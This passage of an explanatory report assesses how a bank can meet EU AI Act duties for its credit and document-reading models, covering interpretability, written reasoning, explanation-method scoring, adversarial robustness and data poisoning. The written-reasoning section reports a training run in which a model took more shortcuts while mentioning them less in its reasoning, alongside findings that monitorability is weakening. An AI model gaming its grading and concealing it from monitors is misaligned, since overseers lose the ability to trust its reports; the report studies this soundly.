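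No additive model can read applicants' letters, so the bank needs other ways to understand its document reader. In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered particular prompts. The researchers trained a second network to describe the model's activity in terms of internal patterns that a person can often name. These patterns are also called features, but they are different from the features on a loan application. The researchers then mapped how the patterns influenced one another in chains called circuits.

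When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers found internal features for Texas, which promoted "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a heatmap, because the researchers changed a suspected cause and saw the predicted effect. But the second network only approximates the model, and the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

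They used a second network because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. A famous neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles" and estimates, from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of one idea, such as a neuron that began by detecting "iy" and grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

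*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, also supports this. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron promotes "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to have two functions if you look only at the prompts, but its contribution is the same in both cases.

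Even if every neuron is readable, there may be too many to follow. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose about twentyfold. Explaining why a model misread one payslip could therefore involve a great many neurons for every word.

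For now, these methods are more useful for investigating a model than for writing to applicants. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than trained classifiers. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. The bank could use such an audit to record the risks of its document reader. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic has shifted its interpretability work towards near-term safety uses and away from decomposing whole models.

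### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The bank's document reader might write that a payslip shows 2,000 euros a month, so the yearly income is 24,000 euros. A loan officer can check the monthly figure against the payslip and then check the multiplication. If both are right, the income is right, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

Treating the text as an account of what happened inside the model is riskier. In the 2025 Anthropic research, a model added 36 and 59 using one internal path that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. COMPL-AI had already rejected such prompted explanations as too unreliable to score.

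Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting a good grade without doing the task properly) also affected the written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

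If those signs track the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of which the reasoning didn't mention, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of which it didn't mention. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. We can't tell from one small run how large the effect would be elsewhere, but the result is a good reason not to reward a document reader for tidy-looking reasoning.

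Models also need written reasoning less than they used to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* in December. In it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of their tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

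This doesn't prove that models' written reasoning is false. The same report found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. It had no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use. But working out a yearly income from a payslip is much easier than a 40-minute competition problem. A frontier model could do it without writing anything, so the bank can't assume that the written steps produced the figure.

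### When the bank buys a closed model

A bank that builds its own model can use any of these methods, but a bank that buys access to a closed model usually gets only the outputs. The supplier may treat the rest as a trade secret.

| Method | Requirement it could support | Who needs access | What the buyer of a closed model lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | Interpretable output (Article 13); human oversight (Article 14) | Whoever calculates the values for each applicant | The trees and the training counts |
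| Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM | Human oversight, if the network is part of a high-risk system | Whoever produces the maps | The gradients and the inner layers |
| Rules and additive models | Articles 13 and 14; explanations to applicants (Article 86) | The loan officer, and ideally the applicant | The rules or curves, if the supplier keeps them secret |
| Circuits and neurons | Documentation of known risks (Articles 11 and 13) | The developer or a specialist auditor | The weights and the neurons' activity |
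| Written reasoning | Human oversight, as text that staff can check | The loan officer | The full text, if the supplier shows only a summary |

An open-weight language model on the bank's own servers would remove the barrier in the fourth row, although the bank would still need specialists. For closed models, even experts can't tell how far the results on neurons apply unless they work for the developer. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this problem for models whose architecture isn't public. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, but doesn't require them to share the weights.

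A supplier could instead run TreeSHAP itself and send the attributions with each score. The bank should require this in the contract and specify the version of TreeSHAP, the reference data and the units. The bank could then check that the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. That would catch careless mistakes but not a dishonest supplier, who could move 10 points from "years at address" to "debt ratio" without changing the total. To detect that, the bank would need permission to query the model often enough to estimate the attributions itself, using the same reference data.

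## Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act's explanation duties

The bank now has more explanation methods than it can use, and neither the AI Act nor the draft standards specify which to pick. To help fill this gap, Sovrano and colleagues ranked ten model-agnostic methods. They rated each method on seven properties, judged how strongly each article of the Act requires each property, and combined the two into a score from 0 to 1. SHAP scores highest (0.80) and LIME lowest (0.40) for explaining a refusal under Article 86.

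### How they made the ratings

Sovrano and colleagues collected 30 surveys that together covered more than 100 explanation algorithms, and aimed to keep those that at least ten surveys cited. Seven of the ten methods they selected are LIME, SHAP, Anchors, CEM, DiCE, partial dependence plots and ICE curves. The other three imitate the black box with rules. A surrogate decision tree is a single tree trained to reproduce the black box's outputs. RuleFit extracts rules from many trees and keeps the most predictive ones, and RuleSHAP is a version of RuleFit that uses SHAP values to favour rules about influential features.

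RuleSHAP probably could not have met the ten-survey rule, because it dates from May 2025. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) introduced it and tested whether it could recover rules planted in language models. On average, its top-ranked rule was correct 57 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for RuleFit. That is a clear improvement, but it is little evidence of how well RuleSHAP would explain loan refusals.

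The ratings run from 1 ("not exhibited") to 5 ("fully exhibited"). ChatGPT (GPT-4o with default settings) produced a first draft. The three researchers then checked it against the literature on each method and settled their disagreements by going back to the sources. They report changing every rating ChatGPT proposed, which suggests they took the review seriously, but they don't report how large the changes were or how often they disagreed.

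Sovrano and colleagues rated ten explanation methods by comparing them with one another and ran no new tests. They rated SHAP above LIME for faithfulness, for instance, because published comparisons favour SHAP. They acknowledge that the ratings are meaningful only relative to these ten methods. A bank therefore can't use a stability rating of 4 to tell how often an explanation of its own model would change.

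### What each article demands

A legal expert on the team translated the Act's explanation duties into demands on the seven properties. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. (What the table calls resistance to manipulation is "adversarial robustness" in the original.)

| | Article 86 | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false positives | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
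| No false negatives | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Completeness | Not required | "Reasonable" | 1 |
| Stability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resistance to manipulation | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparsity (few features) | 1 | Not required | Not required |
| Level of detail | Not required | Not required | 1 |
| Scope | Local | Both | Global |
| Stage | After the decision | Both | Before use |

These demands are an interpretation of the law. Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful explanations" and doesn't mention stability. It is reasonable to infer a stability requirement, since an applicant who got a different main reason each time they asked would have little to contest. The article also requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure, which no method in the ranking can supply. A SHAP chart, for example, doesn't show whether a loan officer reviewed the score.

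The weights are odd in two ways. An optional property counts for more than one that the law partly requires, and the published formula gives no weight for "reasonable", although a weight of 0.75 reproduces the published scores for Articles 13 and 14.

The last two rows of the table filter out some methods. Partial dependence plots are excluded for Article 86 because they describe the whole model, and LIME, Anchors, CEM and DiCE are excluded for Article 11 because they explain single outputs. A method that matches only partially still passes, so partial dependence comes third for Articles 13 and 14, with a score of 0.65. It cannot, however, help a loan officer interpret one applicant's result of 71 percent.

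### Recomputing the Article 86 scores

The seven properties fall into three categories: faithfulness, stability (which includes resistance to manipulation) and complexity. For each category, the formula takes a weighted average of the ratings, divided by 5:

category score = Σ (weight × rating / 5) / Σ weights

The overall score is the plain average of the categories that the article covers, or zero if the method fails the filter. For SHAP under Article 86, this gives

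faithfulness = (1 × 5/5 + 1 × 5/5) / 2 = 1.00

stability = (1 × 4/5 + 0.5 × 4/5) / 1.5 = 0.80

complexity = 3/5 = 0.60

overall = (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.80

Here are the ratings that count for Article 86, with the recomputed scores:

| Method | No false positives | No false negatives | Stability | Resistance to manipulation | Sparsity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
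| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| CEM | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| ICE | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.57 |
| RuleFit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.53 |
| Surrogate decision tree | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.46 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues list only a top three of SHAP, Anchors and RuleSHAP, but CEM and DiCE each have the same total score as RuleSHAP, which is 2. RuleSHAP's category scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, while those of CEM and DiCE are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8. A bank that saw only the published list could conclude that RuleSHAP suits Article 86 better than counterfactuals do, although the framework gives no basis for preferring either.

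### How averaging hides a failed requirement

Anchors ranks second despite a stability rating of 1, the lowest possible. The framework marks stability as mandatory for Article 86, but Anchors' 5 for sparsity makes up for the low rating.

Sparsity has this much influence because it is the only property that counts in its category. The three categories have equal weight, so sparsity makes up a third of the overall score. Stability makes up 22 percent and the two faithfulness properties 17 percent each, although all four are mandatory. The researchers divide by the weights within each category so that a category with many properties can't dominate, but this also makes a property count for more when it is alone in its category. If the formula instead averaged all five properties directly with the same legal weights, RuleSHAP would be second with 0.69 and Anchors fifth with 0.64.

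Reweighting would not solve the underlying problem, though. The program from earlier gives "high debt ratio" as the main reason for every refusal. Its explanations never change, nobody can manipulate them, and they name only one feature, so it would get a 5 for stability, resistance to manipulation and sparsity. Even with a 1 for both faithfulness properties, it would score 0.73, higher than every method in the table except SHAP.

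*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof that any weighted average can rank a system that scores zero on a critical property above one that is mediocre at everything. For example, if the critical property has a weight of one third, a system that scores zero on it but is otherwise perfect gets 0.67 and beats a system that scores 0.6 on every property. The paper concludes that evaluators can use a score to rank systems that already meet the essential constraints, but shouldn't use it to decide whether systems meet them. COMPL-AI's averages have the same flaw.

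A simple alternative is to set a minimum score for each mandatory property. With a minimum of 3, only SHAP and RuleSHAP remain for Article 86. Anchors, CEM, DiCE, LIME and the surrogate tree fail on stability, while ICE and RuleFit fail on sparsity. With a minimum of 4, no method passes, because SHAP scores only 3 for sparsity. Choosing the minimum is therefore another value judgement, and a minimum of 3 treats relative ratings as absolute. For the other articles, the minimum makes little difference because the top three methods all pass.

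The framework could easily accommodate such a rule. Its filter for scope and stage is already pass-or-fail. Sovrano and colleagues also describe lawyers and engineers agreeing on minimum thresholds for each property before choosing a method, but the formula doesn't include those thresholds.

A cap is a gentler option. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Electronic Identity Management Systems* (2025) lets assessors mark a metric as mandatory and attach two caps to it. One limits the score of the mechanism that the metric assesses, and the other limits the score of the mechanism's pillar, the broader aspect of trustworthiness it belongs to. The bank could apply the same idea to the overall score. With a cap of 0.40 for failing on stability, Anchors, CEM and DiCE would all drop to LIME's level. The bank could still see their other strengths, but a high sparsity score would not raise their overall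 scores above the cap.

### Credit for properties a method lacks

Dividing the ratings by 5 turns a 1 into 0.2, so a method gets a fifth of the available credit for a property it does not exhibit. A method rated 1 on every property would score 0.20. Sovrano and colleagues say their formula gives no credit when a method's documentation does not mention a required property, so a method that demonstrably lacks the property gets more credit than one whose documentation omits it.

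The usual fix is min-max scaling, which subtracts the minimum and divides by the range (OECD, *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, 2008). A rating of 1 then becomes 0, and a rating of 5 still becomes 1. SHAP's score falls from 0.80 to 0.75, Anchors' from 0.68 to 0.60, and LIME's from 0.40 to 0.25. The ranking stays the same, so the rescaling matters only to readers who treat the scores as amounts. The researchers encourage that reading by saying a score can be interpreted as "a percentage of regulatory alignment".

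### A sensitivity test that leaves out the ratings

To check whether the results depend on the legal weights, Sovrano and colleagues raised and lowered all the weights together by up to 0.2, keeping them between 0 and 1. They report that the rankings within each category did not change.

The overall ranking is less stable. The small reported effects fit the formula only if raising the weights also gives some weight to properties the law doesn't require. Raising every weight by 0.2 this way leaves SHAP first but drops Anchors from second to fifth.

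The ratings are a bigger source of uncertainty, and the test keeps them fixed. Only 0.011 separates Anchors from the three tied methods, while one extra point for sparsity adds 0.067 to a method's score. Even a point for resistance to manipulation, which has the lowest weight of the five properties, adds 0.022. One sparsity rating is already in doubt, because the researchers write that Anchors and CEM match on sparsity but give Anchors a 5 and CEM a 4 in their table. If both should be 4, Anchors falls to 0.61 and fifth place. If both should be 5, CEM rises to 0.73 and second place.

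The bank could test this by having several people rate the methods independently and reporting the range of scores. Given these margins, SHAP would probably stay first, but the next four methods could finish in any order.

### SHAP's top marks

SHAP's lead depends on its two 5s for faithfulness. Sovrano and colleagues give these scores to exact Shapley values and note that approximations such as Kernel SHAP can be less faithful. But Huang and Marques-Silva showed that even exact values can assign zero to a relevant feature and a nonzero value to an irrelevant one. If influence means relevance in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense, such an explanation has both a false negative and a false positive.

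Such cases may be rare in real models, which might justify a high rating, but they are hard to reconcile with "fully exhibited". With a 4 for both properties, SHAP would score 0.73 and still be first. With a 3 for both, it would score 0.67, level with the three tied methods and just behind Anchors.

SHAP's score of 4 for stability has a different problem. The researchers define stability as similar explanations for similar inputs, but justify the score by saying that SHAP's attributions are usually stable "for a fixed model and input". That means one applicant would usually get the same explanation twice, but it doesn't show that two nearly identical applicants would get similar explanations.

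SHAP values can be stable only if the model's predictions are, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. They plotted the values for one heart patient and the 50 most similar patients. In one case, age counted towards the diagnosis for some patients and against it for others, even among patients of almost the same age. A single stability rating for SHAP can't be right for both that model and one whose predictions vary smoothly.

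### Checking the explanation instead of the method

Günther and colleagues propose that providers check each explanation on the actual model and report the result on an "explanation card". They demonstrate this with a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card for a declined applicant includes advice to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice holds as long as the savings stay above that amount and the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a new job or another dependant could change the decision.

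For a counterfactual, the card covers three assumptions that an applicant might reasonably make:

- Saving more than the suggested amount won't hurt.
- The advice will survive small changes in other features, such as being two years older by the time they reapply.
- Similar applicants would get similar advice.

A complicated model can violate all three, and the applicant can't detect this from the counterfactual alone. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual that fails both the second and the third gives the applicant no reliable information about how the model behaves.

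DiCE scored 1 for stability partly because its search is random, but the applicant may care more about whether the advice they received will still work next year. The bank could require, for example, that every suggested change remain sufficient if the applicant gets two years older and their income changes by 5 percent. It could test this on its own model, but it could not infer the result from a general rating of DiCE.

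The cards are a partial solution. Some will show that an explanation holds only in a tiny region, which is accurate but not much help to the applicant. Günther and colleagues have also not yet tested whether people who read the cards misinterpret explanations less often.

### A mapping without scores

Sovrano and colleagues partly followed the method of Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, who also connect legal and technical demands on explanations but refuse to score the legal side. They list five technical desiderata, all of which they consider measurable: complexity, fidelity (their term for faithfulness), accuracy, robustness (here meaning explanation stability) and homogeneity. Their five legal desiderata are

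- normativity, or giving the information that the applicable laws require
- purposefulness, or serving the aims behind those laws
- truthfulness
- intelligibility
- accessibility.

In their view these legal desiderata are inherently qualitative, and someone has to judge them case by case.

The mapping has three layers. In the first, the bank would establish which laws apply to a refusal and what the explanation is for. If it should help the applicant reapply, that points towards a counterfactual explanation. The second layer links the technical desiderata to the legal ones. Truthfulness depends on fidelity, accuracy, robustness and homogeneity, while intelligibility corresponds to complexity. Accessibility has no technical counterpart, because it depends on things like whether the applicant can find the explanation on the bank's website. In the third layer, the bank checks the finished explanation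 against the legal questions and starts again if it falls short.

That last step could reveal a problem that the scores can't. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues distinguish explaining a decision, which shows how the bank reached the refusal, from justifying it, which shows that the refusal was lawful. If a perfectly faithful explanation revealed that "years at current address" was the deciding factor, SHAP would still score 0.80, but the bank would have to justify using that feature.

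They also keep homogeneity, the equal quality of explanations across groups, which Sovrano and colleagues fold into faithfulness without a rating of its own.

The qualitative mapping has weaknesses too. It does not match particular methods to particular articles, the gap Sovrano and colleagues set out to fill. Its definition of accuracy is questionable because it compares the explanation's predictions with the true outcomes. If the bank's model refuses someone who would have repaid, a faithful explanation should reproduce that mistake, but doing so would lower its accuracy.

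### How a bank could use the ranking

Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores don't prove compliance, depend on context and assume a careful implementation, and that an organisation still needs data governance, human oversight and documentation. They also want legal and technical experts to test whether the scores reflect what the law requires in real cases. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) offer a possible starting point in *The explanation dialogues*, where they asked legal experts what they expect from explanations under the GDPR.

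The bank would need to add the GDPR to the framework anyway. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024) examined the GDPR, product safety and liability law, and the checks that company directors must make before relying on advice. It found that each legal basis requires explanations with different properties, which current methods don't fully provide. Adding a law to the framework is easy because it only means adding a column of demands.

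The parts before the final score are the most useful. The filter stops the bank from submitting a partial dependence plot as the reason for one person's refusal. The table of demands gives the bank's lawyers and engineers specific questions to debate, such as whether Article 86 requires sparsity. The individual ratings show where a method needs extra work, so a bank that prefers Anchors knows to run the method several times and check whether the rule changes.

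Sovrano and colleagues also suggest combining methods, using SHAP as the main evidence and adding simpler rules or counterfactuals for readers who need them. For a refusal, the bank could keep the TreeSHAP values in its file for the complaints officer and put a counterfactual in the letter, after checking on its own model that following the advice would change the decision.

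## Robustness methods and the requirements they can support

The bank has tested its model and its explanations on past applications, most of them honest and correctly typed. Robustness is about what happens when new applications are different. Kowald and colleagues point out that there is no single notion of it, and that even the "generic" robustness scores measure only certain kinds of resistance to attack. The bank has at least four separate problems:

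| What goes wrong | Example | Requirement it answers to | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | A clerk types 2,400 euros instead of 24,000 | Resilience to errors and faults (Article 15) | Noise tests, plausibility checks |
| Changed conditions | A recession | Consistent performance throughout the model's life (Article 15); supervisors' stress tests | Tests on later data, drift monitoring |
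| Deliberately altered inputs | An applicant overstates their income | Resistance to attacks (Article 15, under cybersecurity) | Adversarial training, randomised smoothing |
| Corrupted training data | Someone plants false repayment records | Resistance to data poisoning (Article 15); data governance (Article 10) | Control of data sources, limits on each record's influence |

The standard meant to make Article 15 more specific is unfinished, so the bank has to choose the size of the disturbance and the performance to maintain. For random errors, it might require that typing mistakes in 1 percent of income fields change at most 2 decisions in 1,000. Kowald and colleagues borrow the statistician Peter Huber's rule that small deviations should make results only slightly worse and large ones should never produce nonsense. An income of 2,400 euros is a large deviation, so the software around the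 model should stop and ask the applicant about it.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for manipulated inputs by manipulating its training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *x* for an input, *y* for the true outcome and L for the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is. S is the set of changes an attacker may make. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the prediction as bad as possible. In the outer problem, the developer looks for parameters that keep the average of these worst cases low. Training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of examples, the software finds a damaging change to each one, then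 adjusts the model to get the changed examples right.

For a linear model, the inner problem can be solved exactly. Suppose the bank approves anyone whose score, 2 × income − 3 × debt ratio, is above zero, with both features rescaled. An attacker who can move each feature by up to 0.1 can add at most 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the score. A bad payer with a score of −0.4 could therefore get a loan, so adversarial training would try to push such applicants' scores below −0.5.

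Neural networks have no such formula, so the software repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Mądry and colleagues started this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept arriving at similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The similar losses are evidence that the search works well, but they don't prove that no worse change exists.

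The RobustBench leaderboard tracks how accurately models classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, when an attacker can change every pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. An ordinary model classifies 94.78 percent of unaltered photographs correctly and none under attack. The 2017 model classifies 44.04 percent correctly under attack. As of April 2026, the best model reached 73.71 percent under attack and 93.68 percent on unaltered photographs. On a harder collection with 100 classes, the top entry reached only 42.66 percent under attack.

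These figures can fall when someone finds a better attack. One model on the leaderboard dropped from 71.28 to 64.20 percent this way, and four published defences now score below 2 percent. The results also depend on how S measures the size of a change, because a model that withstands tiny changes to every pixel may not withstand a large change to a few. *Auto-ART* (2026) therefore attacks each model under three measures.

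### Attacks on credit models

Loan applications differ from photographs because their features constrain one another. An applicant who overstates their income also changes their debt ratio. An attack that ignores such links produces impossible applications, which a consistency check would reject, so the model looks more robust than it is. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, used attacks that respect these links against neural networks for tabular data. One of their data sets has 1.2 million credit applications with 28 features and nine constraints. The table gives accuracy in percent on that data set:

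| Network | Ordinary training, unaltered | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, unaltered | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training helped two networks a great deal, barely helped a third and made the other two much worse. The 0.0 on unaltered data is odd, because even a model that gives everyone the same answer should be right about one of the two classes. The figures probably cover only the applications that the model should reject. If so, a model could improve its figure by rejecting more people, and the table wouldn't show how many good payers it rejected.

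In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) found an even stranger result with loans from the American platform Lending Club. Their attacks changed only features that applicants can influence. An ordinary transformer (a type of neural network) ranked a good payer above a defaulter 90.5 percent of the time on unaltered data and 86.8 percent under a gradient attack. After adversarial training, the figure under attack was 98.0 percent, higher than on unaltered data.

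They explain that the attack shifts features by a fixed amount and the model learns to recognise the shift. Their tables suggest a further reason. The model correctly classified the same share of good payers, to three decimals, with and without the gradient attacks, so the attacks apparently altered only the defaulters' applications. Any trace of tampering would then have identified the applicant as a defaulter. In a real bank, people who go on to repay also exaggerate their income, so signs of tampering would be much less useful for predicting default.

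Their comparison across attacks is more useful. The adversarially trained transformer did no better than the ordinary one against random corruption (85.8 versus 86.4 percent). Training on a mixture of attacks raised the figure to 87.5 percent. Adversarial training did not seem to reduce accuracy on unaltered data, which rose from 82.4 to 84.6 percent after training on the gradient attack. But the share of defaulters the model caught, which matters to a bank, fell from 76 to 68 percent.

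None of this applies directly to the bank's own model, because it uses decision trees, which have no useful gradients. Both the attack and the training would have to rely on trial and error instead.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training makes attacks harder but can't rule them out, whereas randomised smoothing can, within limits. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f, such as the network that checks payslips for forgery. To classify a scan, g makes many copies, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs f on them and returns the most common answer.

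Suppose the most common answer has a probability of at least p₁ under this noise, and every other answer has a probability of at most p₂. Then no change to the scan with a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) below

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter g's answer. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326. In practice the software sets p₂ to 1 − p₁, which simplifies the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁). With σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

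The proof uses the worst classifier consistent with these probabilities. An attacker's change shifts all the noisy copies together, and the worst classifier has its boundary at a right angle to that shift. Its probability of giving the leading answer is Φ(2.326 − length/0.5), where length is the size of the change. This is 63 percent for a change of length 1.0, still a majority, and falls to 50 percent at 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius.

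The software has to estimate p₁ by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to find the leading answer and another 100,000 to calculate the lower bound on p₁, with at most a 0.1 percent chance of issuing a false certificate. If 1,000 copies all give the same answer, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.23. With 100,000 it rises only to 1.91, so certifying large radii takes a very large number of samples.

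In 2019, Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 37 percent of test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at a radius of 1.0. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reached 48.0 percent by choosing the noise separately for each image, since low noise is better for small radii and high noise for large ones. A newer classifier with noise fixed at σ = 0.5 reaches 52.4 percent at a radius of 1.0 but certifies nothing at 2.0, where Sun and colleagues reach 17.0 percent. On smaller images, their method took about 23 seconds for each certificate, compared with 14 for fixed noise.

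### What the certificate leaves out

A radius of 1.16 is small for a payslip. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, it covers turning one pixel from white to black. A forger altering a digit might change 200 pixels that much, and that change has a length of √200, or about 14. The certificate therefore covers invisible tampering but not the altered totals the bank wants to detect.

For the credit model, as with counterfactuals, distance is meaningful only once the units are chosen. In raw figures, a radius of 1.16 is little more than one euro of income but more than the whole usual range of the debt ratio. The bank could divide each feature by its standard deviation, say 12,000 euros for income and 0.15 for the debt ratio. The same radius would then cover a change of about 13,900 euros in income alone, 0.17 in the debt ratio alone, or smaller changes in both. The standard certificate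 always covers a ball, which has the same radius in every direction. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes asymmetric versions that cover stretched shapes, which would let the bank allow more change in income than in the debt ratio.

A more basic problem is that someone who earns 13,900 euros less is a riskier borrower, whereas a tiny change to a photograph of a cat doesn't change what it shows. If the bank could certify its decisions at that radius, the model would not be using information that it should. An applicant who followed the bank's advice and paid off some debts might find that it made no difference. Certificates are more useful for small errors, such as incomes rounded to the nearest hundred euros. Gaussian noise also makes little sense for yes-or-no features such as home ownership.

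The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, and it guarantees that the prediction is stable but not that it is correct. If the bank smoothed its trees, TreeSHAP values for the original trees would no longer explain the decisions that applicants received.

### Corrupted training data

Neither method protects the bank if a dishonest broker plants records of invented borrowers who moved often and always repaid. The model would learn from these records during its monthly retraining, and the broker's next clients would look safer than they are. Kowald and colleagues list several countermeasures, including trusted sources, a separate clean data set to dilute the planted records, and checks for unusual patterns in the data or the model. The bank could start by matching every repayment record to an actual payment.

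Differential privacy also helps, but its protection weakens quickly as the number of planted records grows. It limits how much one person's record can change the probability of a given result to a factor of e^ε, and with *k* planted records that limit rises to e^(*k*ε). At ε = 0.1, ten invented borrowers could change the probability by a factor of 2.7, and a hundred by a factor of 22,000.

### Tests on later data and drift monitoring

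The simplest test for changed conditions is to train on older loans and test on newer ones. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) does this with 1.35 million loans, training on those issued before 2010 and testing on each year from 2010 to 2018. It also sets its thresholds for drift, meaning gradual change in the data, using only the earlier loans. The bank should avoid mixing periods, a risk that *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) mentions in its review of earlier work. A random split would put loans from a recession year in both the training and the test data, so the model would be tested on conditions it had already been trained on. Even a careful split by time covers only the conditions of the test years, which in this case included no US recession.

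Once the model is in use, the bank can monitor its applicants. Lenders often use the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each band of a feature with the share at training time:

PSI = Σ (share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

If the shares in three income bands were 30, 50 and 20 percent and are now 50, 38 and 12 percent, the index is 0.18. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are harmless and values above 0.25 require action. The index is between these thresholds, so the bank should investigate.

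The index can't detect a change in how features relate to repayment, and default rates can hide one. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) applies a model trained on American mortgages from 2006 to mortgages from 2010. Between those years, the default rate among borrowers with credit scores below 706 fell from 6.36 to 2.77 percent. Lenders had become much stricter, however, and the borrowers they still accepted defaulted more often than the 2.4 percent the old model predicted. The gap is small, and Lesnik and Schäfer are affiliated with a company that sells this kind of analysis, but the example shows why the bank should compare defaults with predictions and not just with last year's defaults.

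This comparison is slow because a loan may take a year or more to default. Retraining the model every month does not replace it. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) warns that updating the training data without thoroughly testing the new model can cause instability and unintended changes.

### A downturn test for the credit model

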